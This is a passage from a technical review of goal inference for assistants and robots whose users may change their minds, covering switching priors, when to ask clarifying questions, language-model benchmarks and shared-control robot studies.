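In the earlier example, the agent moves four times towards A and then starts moving towards B. Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for helping with the wrong goal, none for helping with the right one, and 2 for asking a question, because it interrupts the user. Suppose also that the user always answers truthfully.

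| Moves seen so far | Probability of A | Cost of helping with A | Cost of helping with B | Cost of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four towards A | 0.96 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 2 | Continue with A |
| Then one towards B | 0.62 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2 | Ask |
| Then a second | 0.27 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2 | Ask |
| Then a third | 0.10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2 | Help with B |

After the second move towards B, the assistant considers B the more likely goal, but it should still ask before switching. Switching has a 27% chance of being an error with a loss of 10, so its expected loss is 2.7, which is more than the loss from asking. An assistant that assumes the goal never changes would give A a probability of 0.94 and continue helping with A, with an expected loss of only 0.6.

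With two goals, the assistant should ask whenever the probability of the less likely goal exceeds the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error, which is 0.2 here. Only this ratio matters, so halving the penalty for an error has the same effect as doubling the penalty for asking.

| Cost of an error | Cost of a question | After one move towards B | After two | After three | After four |
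|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Continue with A | Help with B | Help with B | Help with B |
| 10 | 3 | Ask | Help with B | Help with B | Help with B |
| 10 | 2 | Ask | Ask | Help with B | Help with B |
| 20 | 2 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Help with B |

The possibility of a switch keeps the probability of A from rising above about 0.964. So if the penalty for an error is more than about 28 times the penalty for a question, the rule makes the assistant ask before every action, even if the user has never wavered. A designer could avoid this by increasing the penalty for each repeated question, or by checking whether γ is really as high as 0.1.

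One kind of error can also be worse than the other. Suppose helping with B when the user still wants A has a loss of 30, because the assistant has to undo its earlier work. Helping with B after the third move would then have an expected loss of 3.1, so the assistant should ask at that point. It should switch without asking only after the fourth move.

### Waiting, asking and making the next move count

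An assistant that waits will see one more move before it decides. After the first move towards B, there is a 56% chance that the next move will be towards A, in which case the assistant can continue at an expected cost of 1.4. Otherwise, asking is still the best option, at a cost of 2. The average is about 1.7, so waiting is better than asking straight away if the delay costs less than 0.3. After the second move towards B, that limit rises to 0.6.

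The value of information is how much learning something improves the expected outcome of a decision. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites the classic theorem that, for a single decision-maker, this value is never negative. The assistant therefore only has to weigh it against the drawbacks of getting the information, such as a delay or an annoyed user.

The assistant can also act to make the user's next move more informative. If A and B lie along the same corridor, the assistant can't tell which one the user wants from a few more steps along it. If the assistant opens a door that creates a short cut to B, a user who walks past the door probably isn't going to B. Suppose opening the door raises the chance that the next move points to the true goal from 80% to 95%. If the user has made one move towards B, opening the door reduces the expected loss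 after the assistant sees the next move from 1.7 to 0.5. Opening the door and watching is then better than asking if it adds less than 1.5 to that loss.

When goals can change, a user's answer becomes less reliable over time. If the user says they want B and then does nothing informative, with γ at 0.1, the probability of B falls to 0.90 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.76 after three, when it becomes worth asking again. In a fixed-goal model, the assistant would not need to ask again after one truthful answer. Long jobs are risky for the same reason. Even if the assistant knows the goal when it starts a five-move job, there is only a 59% chance that the user will keep that goal throughout, so help that comes in small steps or is easy to undo has an advantage.

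### Formal models of assistance

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, put this problem into mathematical form as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions but not the goal, and it can always choose to do nothing. After each action by the user, it updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, then scores each thing it could do by

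H(action) = Σ P(g | observations) × Q_g(state, action)

where Q_g is the value of the action if the goal were known to be g and the assistant helped perfectly from then on. This is the expected-cost rule with the costs worked out by planning. When the goals are about equally likely, the assistant often does best by doing nothing, which at least doesn't hinder the user.

The score H is calculated as if the assistant will know the goal after its next action, so an action doesn't score higher for helping the assistant learn the goal. Fern and colleagues suggest that looking a few steps ahead would let the assistant choose when to ask questions, but they didn't include questions in their experiments. They argue that users often reveal their goals quickly anyway. In their tests, looking further ahead improved performance only slightly and took much more computation.

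In their model, the user picks a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. They list users who change their intentions among the problems for future work. One of their main results depends on this assumption of a fixed goal. In a simplified version, the assistant offers to help with a particular action, and the user accepts if the action suits their goal. An assistant facing N equally likely goals then guesses wrong at most log₂ N times, or at most three times with eight goals, because each refusal rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If the user can change goals, a goal that the assistant has ruled out may become the right one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

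The assistant can easily fix its belief update by allowing for a goal switch before it weighs the new action. Planning is harder to fix because Q_g is calculated as if the user will still want g when the help arrives, so it overestimates the value of slow help.

Later work treats assistance as a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from a move depends on how the human chooses moves in general. In its example, the human again has a fixed goal, to build one of two shapes, and can usually place the next block at the side or on top. The robot may learn little from a block at the side if the human places blocks out of habit, and a lot if the human is trying to show it which shape they want.

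*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models the user with two sets of hidden parameters, one for what they want and one for their biases, so an assistant that offers advice can allow for mistakes without inferring a new goal. *NOPA* (2023) comes closest to a switching-goal model. Its problem definition includes the probability of each next goal given the present goal, the state and the helper's action, and it penalizes every action the helper takes. But its algorithm runs until the user reaches a single "true goal".

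### Words as evidence

Users also talk, and a sentence can enter the calculation in the same way as a movement. The assistant needs to know how probable the sentence would be if the user had each goal:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal)

One clear sentence can outweigh several moves. Suppose the agent in the example has moved four times towards A, and the probability that it still wants A, allowing for a switch, is 0.87. If it then says "Let's go to B instead", which is, say, 100 times as probable from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A, the probability of A falls to 0.06 and the assistant can help with B at once. If the agent instead asks "Is B still open?", which might be only twice as probable from someone who wants B, the probability of A falls to 0.77 and the assistant should ask.

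In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used a version of the puzzle with doors, keys and gems in which a human player gives a robot one instruction at the start. For each gem, their model computes a joint plan for the two players and selects the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. GPT-3, a language model, then estimates how likely the human would be to use that instruction to ask for those actions.

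In one maze, the player asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The player could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the player probably wants the yellow or blue gem. People and the model inferred this before anyone had moved.

The researchers showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom didn't see the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgments was 0.96 with instructions and 0.93 without. Before the first move, people who had read the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the others. By the last judgment, both groups were above 0.9. The instruction mainly helped people infer the goal sooner, which matters because an assistant needs to know the goal early.

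The people in that study only watched. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) makes the same kind of inference, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. An assistant should not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the user wants. If it has stood still and assumes that both players are following a shared plan, it may conclude that the user wants something that needs no help. The model therefore updates its belief only on what the user does and says.

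The table gives its results on 30 puzzles.

| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal | Length of the joint plan, relative to using both |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 |

The model's goal inferences had a correlation of 0.93 with the judgments of 100 people, and its choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96. In one puzzle with two red doors, the player asks the assistant to unlock one. The assistant picks the door that leads to both the blue and the green gem, so it can help without knowing which gem the player wants. The expected-cost rule selects such actions automatically, and they are often better than asking a question.

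Each puzzle had a single fixed goal, and the assistant couldn't ask questions. Like Fern's group, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a shortcut that ignores the value of finding out more. They name clarifying questions as a next step.

Puzzle goals also come from a short list, while a user in conversation might want almost anything. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) have a language model play a person with a given goal and measure how likely that person would be to say what the user said. They do the same for a person with no stated goal. Suppose the assistant is considering cocoa and noodles, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing." A person with no stated goal would be more likely to say this than a person who wants cocoa or noodles, so the system proposes new goals. It drops a goal that has been the least likely for several rounds or that the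 language model labels irrelevant. The list can therefore follow a user who changes their mind, but the method doesn't include a probability that the user has done so.

### Conversations in which the user changes course

If a user asks for a table on Friday and then mentions Saturday, an assistant has to work out whether the user is correcting the day, wondering aloud, starting to plan something else, or misspeaking.

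Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) formalize some of these distinctions in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They describe what the user wants as a task plus a set of details, some of which the user hasn't revealed yet. The user can reveal a detail ("I am vegan") without changing the goal, revise a detail (moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking a table) while keeping some of the old details. The researchers use this scheme to script simulated users, and the assistants they test don't use it for inference. After two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and from 86% to 80% on software problems.

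*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of interruption on the same 414 tasks. In one, a user asks for the price of four bags, suggests two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. The table gives the average accuracy of eight language models.

| How the user presents the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
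| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Most of the loss comes from spreading out the task and occurs before the user proposes any change. The loss was only about one percentage point larger with accepted changes than with harmless clarification. Rejected changes did the most damage, although they leave the task unchanged. Many of the new errors contained the rejected value, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treated whatever the user had mentioned as still in force. In inverse planning terms, these models treat a mention of B as proof that the user has adopted B.

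Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found a larger effect with more changes. Their simulated users add, delete and replace requirements, sometimes over dozens of turns. Models scored 0.73 on conversations without revisions, almost as high as on a single message (0.78), but only 0.47 on equally long conversations with revisions. The researchers added a separate program that lists the requirements still in force, which raised the average score in their main test from 0.37 to 0.47. Giving the model the true final list raised it to only 0.55. Better inference about what the user wants would therefore close part of the gap, but these models often failed to act on the right goal even when they were given it.

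A model can also detect a change without acting on it. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, at each turn whether the user had moved to a new topic and which earlier turns were still relevant. In casual chats, GPT-4o-mini detected the changes fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But at every change of topic, it still listed earlier turns as relevant. Phrases that signalled a change helped all the models. Most found changes harder to detect later in a conversation. A fixed-goal observer would show the same pattern because old evidence accumulates, but long conversations may be harder for other reasons.

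Other researchers have designed tests and products for users who change goals. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) gives simulated customers of banks, shops and airlines a fixed sequence of goals and measures how well an assistant recovers after each change. The search assistant in *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) indicates at each turn whether the user's goal has shifted and summarizes whatever is still relevant.

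*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game in which the user has a changing set of goals, with a probability for each possible next set. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add "no dairy". Instead of calculating those probabilities, the working system has a language model compare candidate sets two at a time and ranks the sets by how often they win. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always picked the right answer when it was among the candidates, while asking the language model directly succeeded about 60% of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, it was right only a third of the time, no better than the simpler methods.

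### What a switching prior would add

None of these systems estimates the probability that the user's goal has changed since the last turn, and as of late 2026 no other published conversational assistant appears to do so. The closest is a prompt in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which instructs a language model to do Bayesian updating with one model of what users say and another of how their state changes. The hidden state is the user's readiness to change a habit, rather than the user's goal. The prompt allows only small corrections, which amounts to describing a low γ in words.

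An assistant with a numerical prior could weigh different readings of a remark against each other. Suppose that at any turn, a user who has asked for a restaurant reservation on Friday has a 10% chance of correcting the day, a 5% chance of asking about another day out of curiosity, and a 1% chance of naming the wrong day by accident. The next table gives invented probabilities of each kind of user choosing particular words.

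| Explanation | Prior | Chance of "What about Saturday?" | Resulting probability | Chance of "Make it Saturday" | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 10% | 20% | 56% | 20% | 95% |
| Curiosity | 5% | 30% | 42% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| Slip | 1% | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |

With the earlier costs, the assistant should ask after "What about Saturday?", because changing the booking has a 44% chance of being wrong. After "Make it Saturday", it can go ahead. Firm wording makes mere curiosity very unlikely, but someone can name the wrong day by mistake just as firmly as the right one. If the restaurant charges heavily for a mistaken booking, even a 5% chance of such a slip justifies repeating the day back to the user.

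What the assistant should remember also depends on the explanation. A correction replaces the day and keeps the number of guests, while curiosity and slips require no change. If the user has started planning a different event, the assistant should keep only the details that also apply to the new event. It would therefore need a separate prior for each kind of change, rather than a single γ.

An ordinary program should probably do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether language models can update beliefs correctly from evidence in a prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, they could not. In both test environments, every model ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points too low. A language model could still estimate how likely the words are under each explanation, as in the two puzzle studies, and the program could then apply Bayes'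 rule.

The priors would have to come from real conversations. In the benchmarks, researchers decide how often simulated users change their minds, so an assistant that learned its priors there would expect too many changes from ordinary users, or too few. The main scores also depend on the finished task and don't penalize interruptions, so they can't be used to tell whether an assistant asked at the right time. To test that, researchers would need users who can answer questions and a score that deducts points for each question.

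## Robots tested with partners who change goals

Steering a robot arm with a joystick is slow, because the arm can move and turn in more ways than the joystick has directions, and the user has to keep switching between control modes. A robot that can infer which object the user wants can do part of the steering. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built one that allows for a change of goal. After each new observation, it computes

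P(goal i now) ∝ P(position | i) × P(joystick command | i) × Σⱼ P(i now | j before) × P(j before)

Jain and Argall's method infers goals online from two kinds of evidence. It uses the switching rule from Baker and colleagues' 2007 paper, with γ set to 0.1.

In the model, the probability of the arm's position falls exponentially with the arm's distance from the object. The probability of a command follows the softmax rule, where Q measures how closely the command matches the one the robot would use to reach that object.

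The effect of a γ of 0.1 depends on how often the robot updates. At ten updates a second, goals would last one second on average. The switching rule also usefully limits how confident the robot becomes when the arm pauses. If the arm pauses nearer to a cup than to a bowl, each new reading of its position repeats the last one, but the robot counts it as fresh evidence. If each reading favours the cup by 1.5 to 1, a fixed-goal observer would have odds of 58 to 1 after ten readings, while with γ at 0.1 the odds never rise above about 4.8 to 1.

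The robot decides whether to help by subtracting the probability of the second most likely goal from that of the most likely one. It does nothing if the difference is 30% or less, and contributes up to 70% of the movement once the difference exceeds 90%. In the earlier example, with four moves towards A and then two towards B, such a robot would give full help towards A, stop helping after the first move towards B, and start helping towards B after the second.

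### Tests with real changes of goal

Jain and Argall ran two studies with the same 12 people, none of whom had used a robot arm before. In one, participants watched the arm replay 30 movements recorded by an expert, in scenes with two to four objects. In eight of the movements, the expert switched target objects partway through. Participants named the object they thought the arm was heading for, and could change their answer or say "not sure" at any time. They changed their answers quickly after a switch, but were wrong more often in these trials than in the others. The maze experiments could not provide this evidence because they had no real goal switches.

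The robot's method was right more often than the participants, partly because the participants often chose to say they were unsure. Jain and Argall also tested a rule that uses only the current distance to each object, and a fixed-goal method that compares the path so far with the shortest route. The distance rule's predictions stayed uncertain until the arm had almost arrived.

In the other study, participants steered the arm themselves through four tasks. In one extra trial per task, they deliberately switched goals and pressed a button when they did. The fixed-goal method was slightly more accurate when the goal stayed the same, and the switching method was slightly more accurate when it changed, but neither difference was statistically significant. After a switch, however, the fixed-goal method often gave a high probability to the wrong object, and it scored significantly worse on a measure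 that penalizes confident errors (p < 0.01). It was also the quickest to offer correct help, and the only method that a change of goal didn't delay.

Participants finished faster with the robot's help than without it (p < 0.001), and faster still when the robot used their joystick commands as well as the arm's position (p < 0.05). However, they always did the tasks without help first, then with the position-only version, then with the full one, so practice may explain part of both improvements. Jain and Argall didn't test their method with γ set to zero, which would have shown how much the switching rule contributed.

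Only some later robots include such a rule. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) and *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) both use the same one. The 2022 paper also keeps some probability on tasks the worker has already finished, because the worker may repeat a task if the robot's attempt fails. The update in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines the operator's commands with the direction of their gaze but has no term for a switch, so it is a fixed-goal model.

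### Finding the actions that still matter

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) designed a robot for tasks in which work done towards one goal can still be useful after a person switches to another. In cooking, for example, vegetables chopped for a salad can go into a stew, whereas reaching for a cup doesn't help someone who then decides on the bowl. The researchers wanted the robot to work without conversation, and give the example of a bricklayer on a noisy building site who moves indoors when it rains. The bricklayer can still use the water and buckets the robot has brought, but doesn't need more mortar.

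The robot has a list of possible recipes and a large store of action sequences for making each one. It also keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions still serve the current goal. When the person does something new, the robot adds it to every subset and checks whether some recipe could include all the actions in that subset. It assumes the goal is the same if at least one subset fits a recipe, and otherwise infers that the person has switched goals.

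In a simplified kitchen example, the person takes out a cucumber, then a salad bowl, and then puts a pan of water on the stove. No recipe uses all three, so the robot infers that the person has switched goals and must decide which actions to keep. It ranks past actions by how many stored sequences contain them and discards the least common first. In this example, only salads use the bowl, while both salads and stews use cucumber, so it discards the bowl. The cucumber and the pan of water could both belong to a stew, so the robot keeps that subset and continues looking for others, such as the pan of water alone, which could also be the start of oatmeal.

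The robot chooses its next action by looking three actions ahead and considering the five most likely options at each point. It prefers actions that would help with many of the recipes still possible. For example, if three recipes are possible, fetching a spoon might help with all of them, collecting water with two, and adding avocado with one, so the robot fetches the spoon. Nobody can repeat an action in this task, so the person then has to choose among the more distinctive actions, which reveals more about the recipe. The robot therefore gets information while doing useful work, without interrupting to ask a question.

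### Results in the simulated kitchen

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot on 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. A simulated partner could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. They ran every pair three times, each time with a different kind of partner. One kept the same goal, one switched goals but otherwise acted perfectly, and one switched goals and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. Partner and robot took turns, and a run without mistakes took an average of 28.7 actions.

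The experiment used four measures: how many steps the robot took to name the new recipe after a switch, how far through the run it made its last wrong guess, how many unnecessary actions the pair took, and how often the robot's guess was right. When the partner switched goals, the new method did better than Jain and Argall's filter on all four, whether or not the partner made mistakes. It also did better than two methods that choose informative actions but assume a fixed goal. When the partner never switched, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the run. The new method added few unnecessary actions with any partner.

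These results show that the whole system works better than the filter in this kitchen, but not which part is responsible. The new robot differs from the filter's robot in how it detects switches, what it remembers and how it chooses actions. The filter's robot picks the action most similar to its partner's latest one and doesn't try to prompt moves that would reveal the partner's goal. The researchers could have separated the effect of action choice from the other two by giving the filter the new robot's rule for choosing actions.

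Each run also contained at most one switch, a limit Ghose and colleagues imposed to make the runs comparable. The method doesn't require this limit, but after several switches, the record would contain steps from several abandoned recipes, and the right subset of steps might not be among the three the robot keeps. The simulated partners also never waited, repeated a step or cooked something that wasn't on the robot's list.

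The test with a real robot was only a demonstration, in which one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot had fetched yogurt and a glass for the smoothie. When the researcher put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the robot detected the switch and began to help with the parfait. When the robot used the filter instead, it didn't recognize the new recipe until the last step. The researcher took the same first steps both times, switched at the same point and made no mistakes. A participant who didn't know how the robot worked might have switched less clearly or might not have followed the robot's lead.

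### When a mistake looks like a switch

The rule for detecting a switch can easily mistake an error for a change of goal. If someone making a salad picks up chocolate by accident, the robot adds the chocolate to every subset. If no recipe on its list combines chocolate with the other actions in any subset, the robot infers a new goal. Having several subsets helps somewhat, because the chocolate may fit one of them, but the rule doesn't account for how common mistakes are.

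In the simulation, the partner made mistakes more often than it switched goals. It took about 14 of the 28.7 actions in a run and erred 10% of the time, so it averaged 1.4 mistakes per run but switched only once. If every mistake and every switch produced one action that fitted no subset, about 58% of the alarms would be false. The true share is probably lower, because some mistakes fit another recipe.

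A false alarm can also lead to a second one. The robot includes the latest action in every subset it rebuilds, so after the accident it looks only for recipes with chocolate. When the person goes back to the lettuce, the subsets may fail again, and the robot then has to rebuild them. It evidently recovers well enough, because it still took few unnecessary actions with the error-prone partner. Its preference for generally useful actions probably helps, since fetching a spoon does no harm if the alarm was false.

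An assistant that uses graded probabilities can respond differently to the accident. Suppose there are only two recipes and the assistant is initially sure that the person is making a salad. The person makes mistakes 10% of the time and has a 7% chance of switching recipes before each action. After one action that fits only the other recipe, the probability of a switch is 40%. It rises to 87% if the next action also fits the other recipe, and falls to 7% if the person returns to the salad. With these probabilities, the assistant can wait one turn before changing what it does.

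The consistency rule also has the advantage of not needing an estimate of how often people switch goals or make mistakes. But its store of recipes must be nearly complete, since it would flag an unfamiliar way to make a salad just as it flags chocolate. The two approaches could be combined by giving each subset a probability, with a small allowance for mistakes, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

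### Do short memories lose useful evidence?

Ghose and colleagues argue that filters like Jain and Argall's rely on a short history of actions, and so can't determine which past actions are still relevant after a goal switch. Each goal's probability in the filter does still reflect evidence from before the latest action, but the filter can't go back and reassign an old action to a different goal.

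To see the effect in the simplified kitchen, suppose the recipes are salad, stew and smoothie, and γ is 0.1. Cucumber fits salad and stew, the bowl fits only salad, and water fits stew and smoothie. An action has a probability of 0.3 under a recipe it fits and 0.01 under any other. After the cucumber, stew is 30 times as likely as smoothie. After the bowl and the water, the filter gives stew 48%, smoothie 34% and salad 18%, so stew is only 1.4 times as likely as smoothie. The robot with subsets would still count the cucumber in favour of stew.

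Whether the filter should treat a cucumber already on the counter as evidence for stew depends on how people choose new goals. They may well prefer a recipe that uses the cucumber, in which case it is evidence for stew. But in the simulation, the partner switched to each of the other 29 recipes equally often, regardless of the ingredients already out. The cucumber therefore gave no information about the next recipe, and the filter correctly gave it little weight.

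Past actions can still help a robot interpret what follows. A person who has switched to stew won't fetch a second cucumber, so the robot shouldn't treat the missing step as evidence against stew. But the robot can see that a cucumber is already on the counter without remembering who put it there or why. A filter that included the kitchen's contents in the world state, as the maze models include walls, could track which steps remained. The argument is therefore stronger against a filter that uses only the latest action than against Bayesian filtering in general. Ghose and colleagues themselves say that passive observation isn't a fundamental limitation of Bayesian inference.

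### Drawing out a partner who never switches

The same group studied revealing moves further in 2026, but without goal changes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, explicitly assume that people keep the same goal throughout a task. Their method looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. It scores a situation by comparing the likely next actions for every pair of goals:

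M(state, history) = Σ D(next action under goal i, next action under goal j)

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If the next step is the same for every goal, M is zero and watching that step reveals nothing about the goal. In one example, a person and a robot have collected ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot finishes gathering them instead of putting anything in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to decide where to put the kale, and that choice shows which dish they are making.

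The next table gives the simulation results for 30 recipes that took an average of 18.7 actions.

| How the robot chooses its actions | Unnecessary actions per recipe |
|---|---|
| Leads to critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Seeks the largest change in its beliefs, with a reward for helping | 7.02 |
| Leads to critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Helps with the likeliest recipe without trying to draw out revealing moves | 11.0 |

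The difference between 0.70 and 9.46 is good evidence that remembering past actions helps when the goal is fixed. Without this history, the robot fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses. In two physical demonstrations, again with one of the researchers as the partner, the full method took one unnecessary action in one demonstration and three in the other, while the other methods took seven to ten.

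This memory would hinder the robot if the person changed goals. In the formal update, if none of the known ways to make stew includes putting kale in a bowl, that action permanently reduces the probability of stew to zero, even if the person then changes their mind and reaches for the pan. The working version estimates the probabilities with a neural network, which may not rule out recipes so completely, but the researchers trained it only on sequences for a single recipe. Revealing moves make the problem worse because they let the robot rule out recipes sooner.

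### Goals that nobody listed in advance

All of these robots choose from a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* describes a robot arm that makes its own list as the user steers it with a joystick. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven or picking up a sponge. The system asks for many proposals at once, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered:

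coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once / total number of proposals)

The system stops proposing goals when coverage reaches 95% and drops those that came up only once. For example, 20 proposals might include opening the oven 11 times, picking up the sponge 8 times and throwing the mustard once. The system would discard the mustard and start with probabilities of 58% for the oven and 42% for the sponge. It then updates these probabilities according to how well the user's joystick movements match those that would serve each goal.

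In the mathematical description, the user's goal can change at any time, but the system has no switch probability. Between rounds of proposals, it updates its beliefs as if the goal were fixed. It caps the probability of any goal at 95%. With two goals, the switching-goal model has the same limit when γ is 0.05, but in this system old evidence doesn't fade while the probabilities are below the cap.

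The robot helps only when one goal's probability exceeds 80%, and even then it contributes 10% of the movement, so the user can always override it. Suppose there are two goals, the old one is at the cap, and each new joystick input is four times as probable under the new one. The robot would keep helping with the old goal after one such input, stop after the second and start helping with the new goal after the fourth. If the user's movements go against every goal on the list, the robot stops helping at once and returns full control, so it can respond to a new goal before the language model has added it to the list.

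Twelve people tested the arm on household tasks at a table, with a limit of 90 seconds per task. They also tried steering without help, a system that took their goal as spoken input and blended in its own movements, and a system that inferred the goal and then did the task itself. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new method, and the other preferred steering without help. With the new method, success rates and completion times were similar to those for steering without help, but people spent less time at the controls.

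On tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, people succeeded 100% of the time with the new method by their third attempt, compared with about 67% with the system that heard the goal. This comparison is biased towards the new method because people repeated these tasks only with that method. The extra attempts let the robot learn from the users' corrections, but they also gave the users practice.

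The study tested changing goals in a limited sense. People moved from one task to the next, and the robot had to work out what they wanted each time, but no task required them to abandon it halfway. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the robot follows a series of tasks than of how well it notices a change of mind.

### What each system remembers after a switch

The systems keep very different records of what happened before a change of goal.

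| System | What it carries forward | How earlier actions count towards the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Argall, 2018 | One probability per goal | Through the old probabilities, with less and less weight |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2025 | All of the person's actions, and up to three subsets that may still matter | Fully, if they fit the new recipe; otherwise not at all |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2026 | All of the person's actions, and one probability per recipe | Fully, including those that count against the new recipe |
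| *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* | Lists of completed and rejected goals, and recordings of how the user did each task | Through the language model's next proposals |

What a robot should remember depends partly on whether the person might go back to the old goal. Suppose someone leaves a half-made salad to start a stew, then returns to it. Jain and Argall's filter always keeps some probability on the salad, so a few clear actions would raise it again, but the filter doesn't record how much of the salad was done. The 2025 cooking robot still has the full list of actions and could pick out the ones for the salad again. The joystick system might have recorded the salad as a rejected goal, in which case whether it helps would depend on the language model proposing salad again. The fixed-goal robot from 2026 could do best, because it may have assumed throughout that the person was still making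 the salad.
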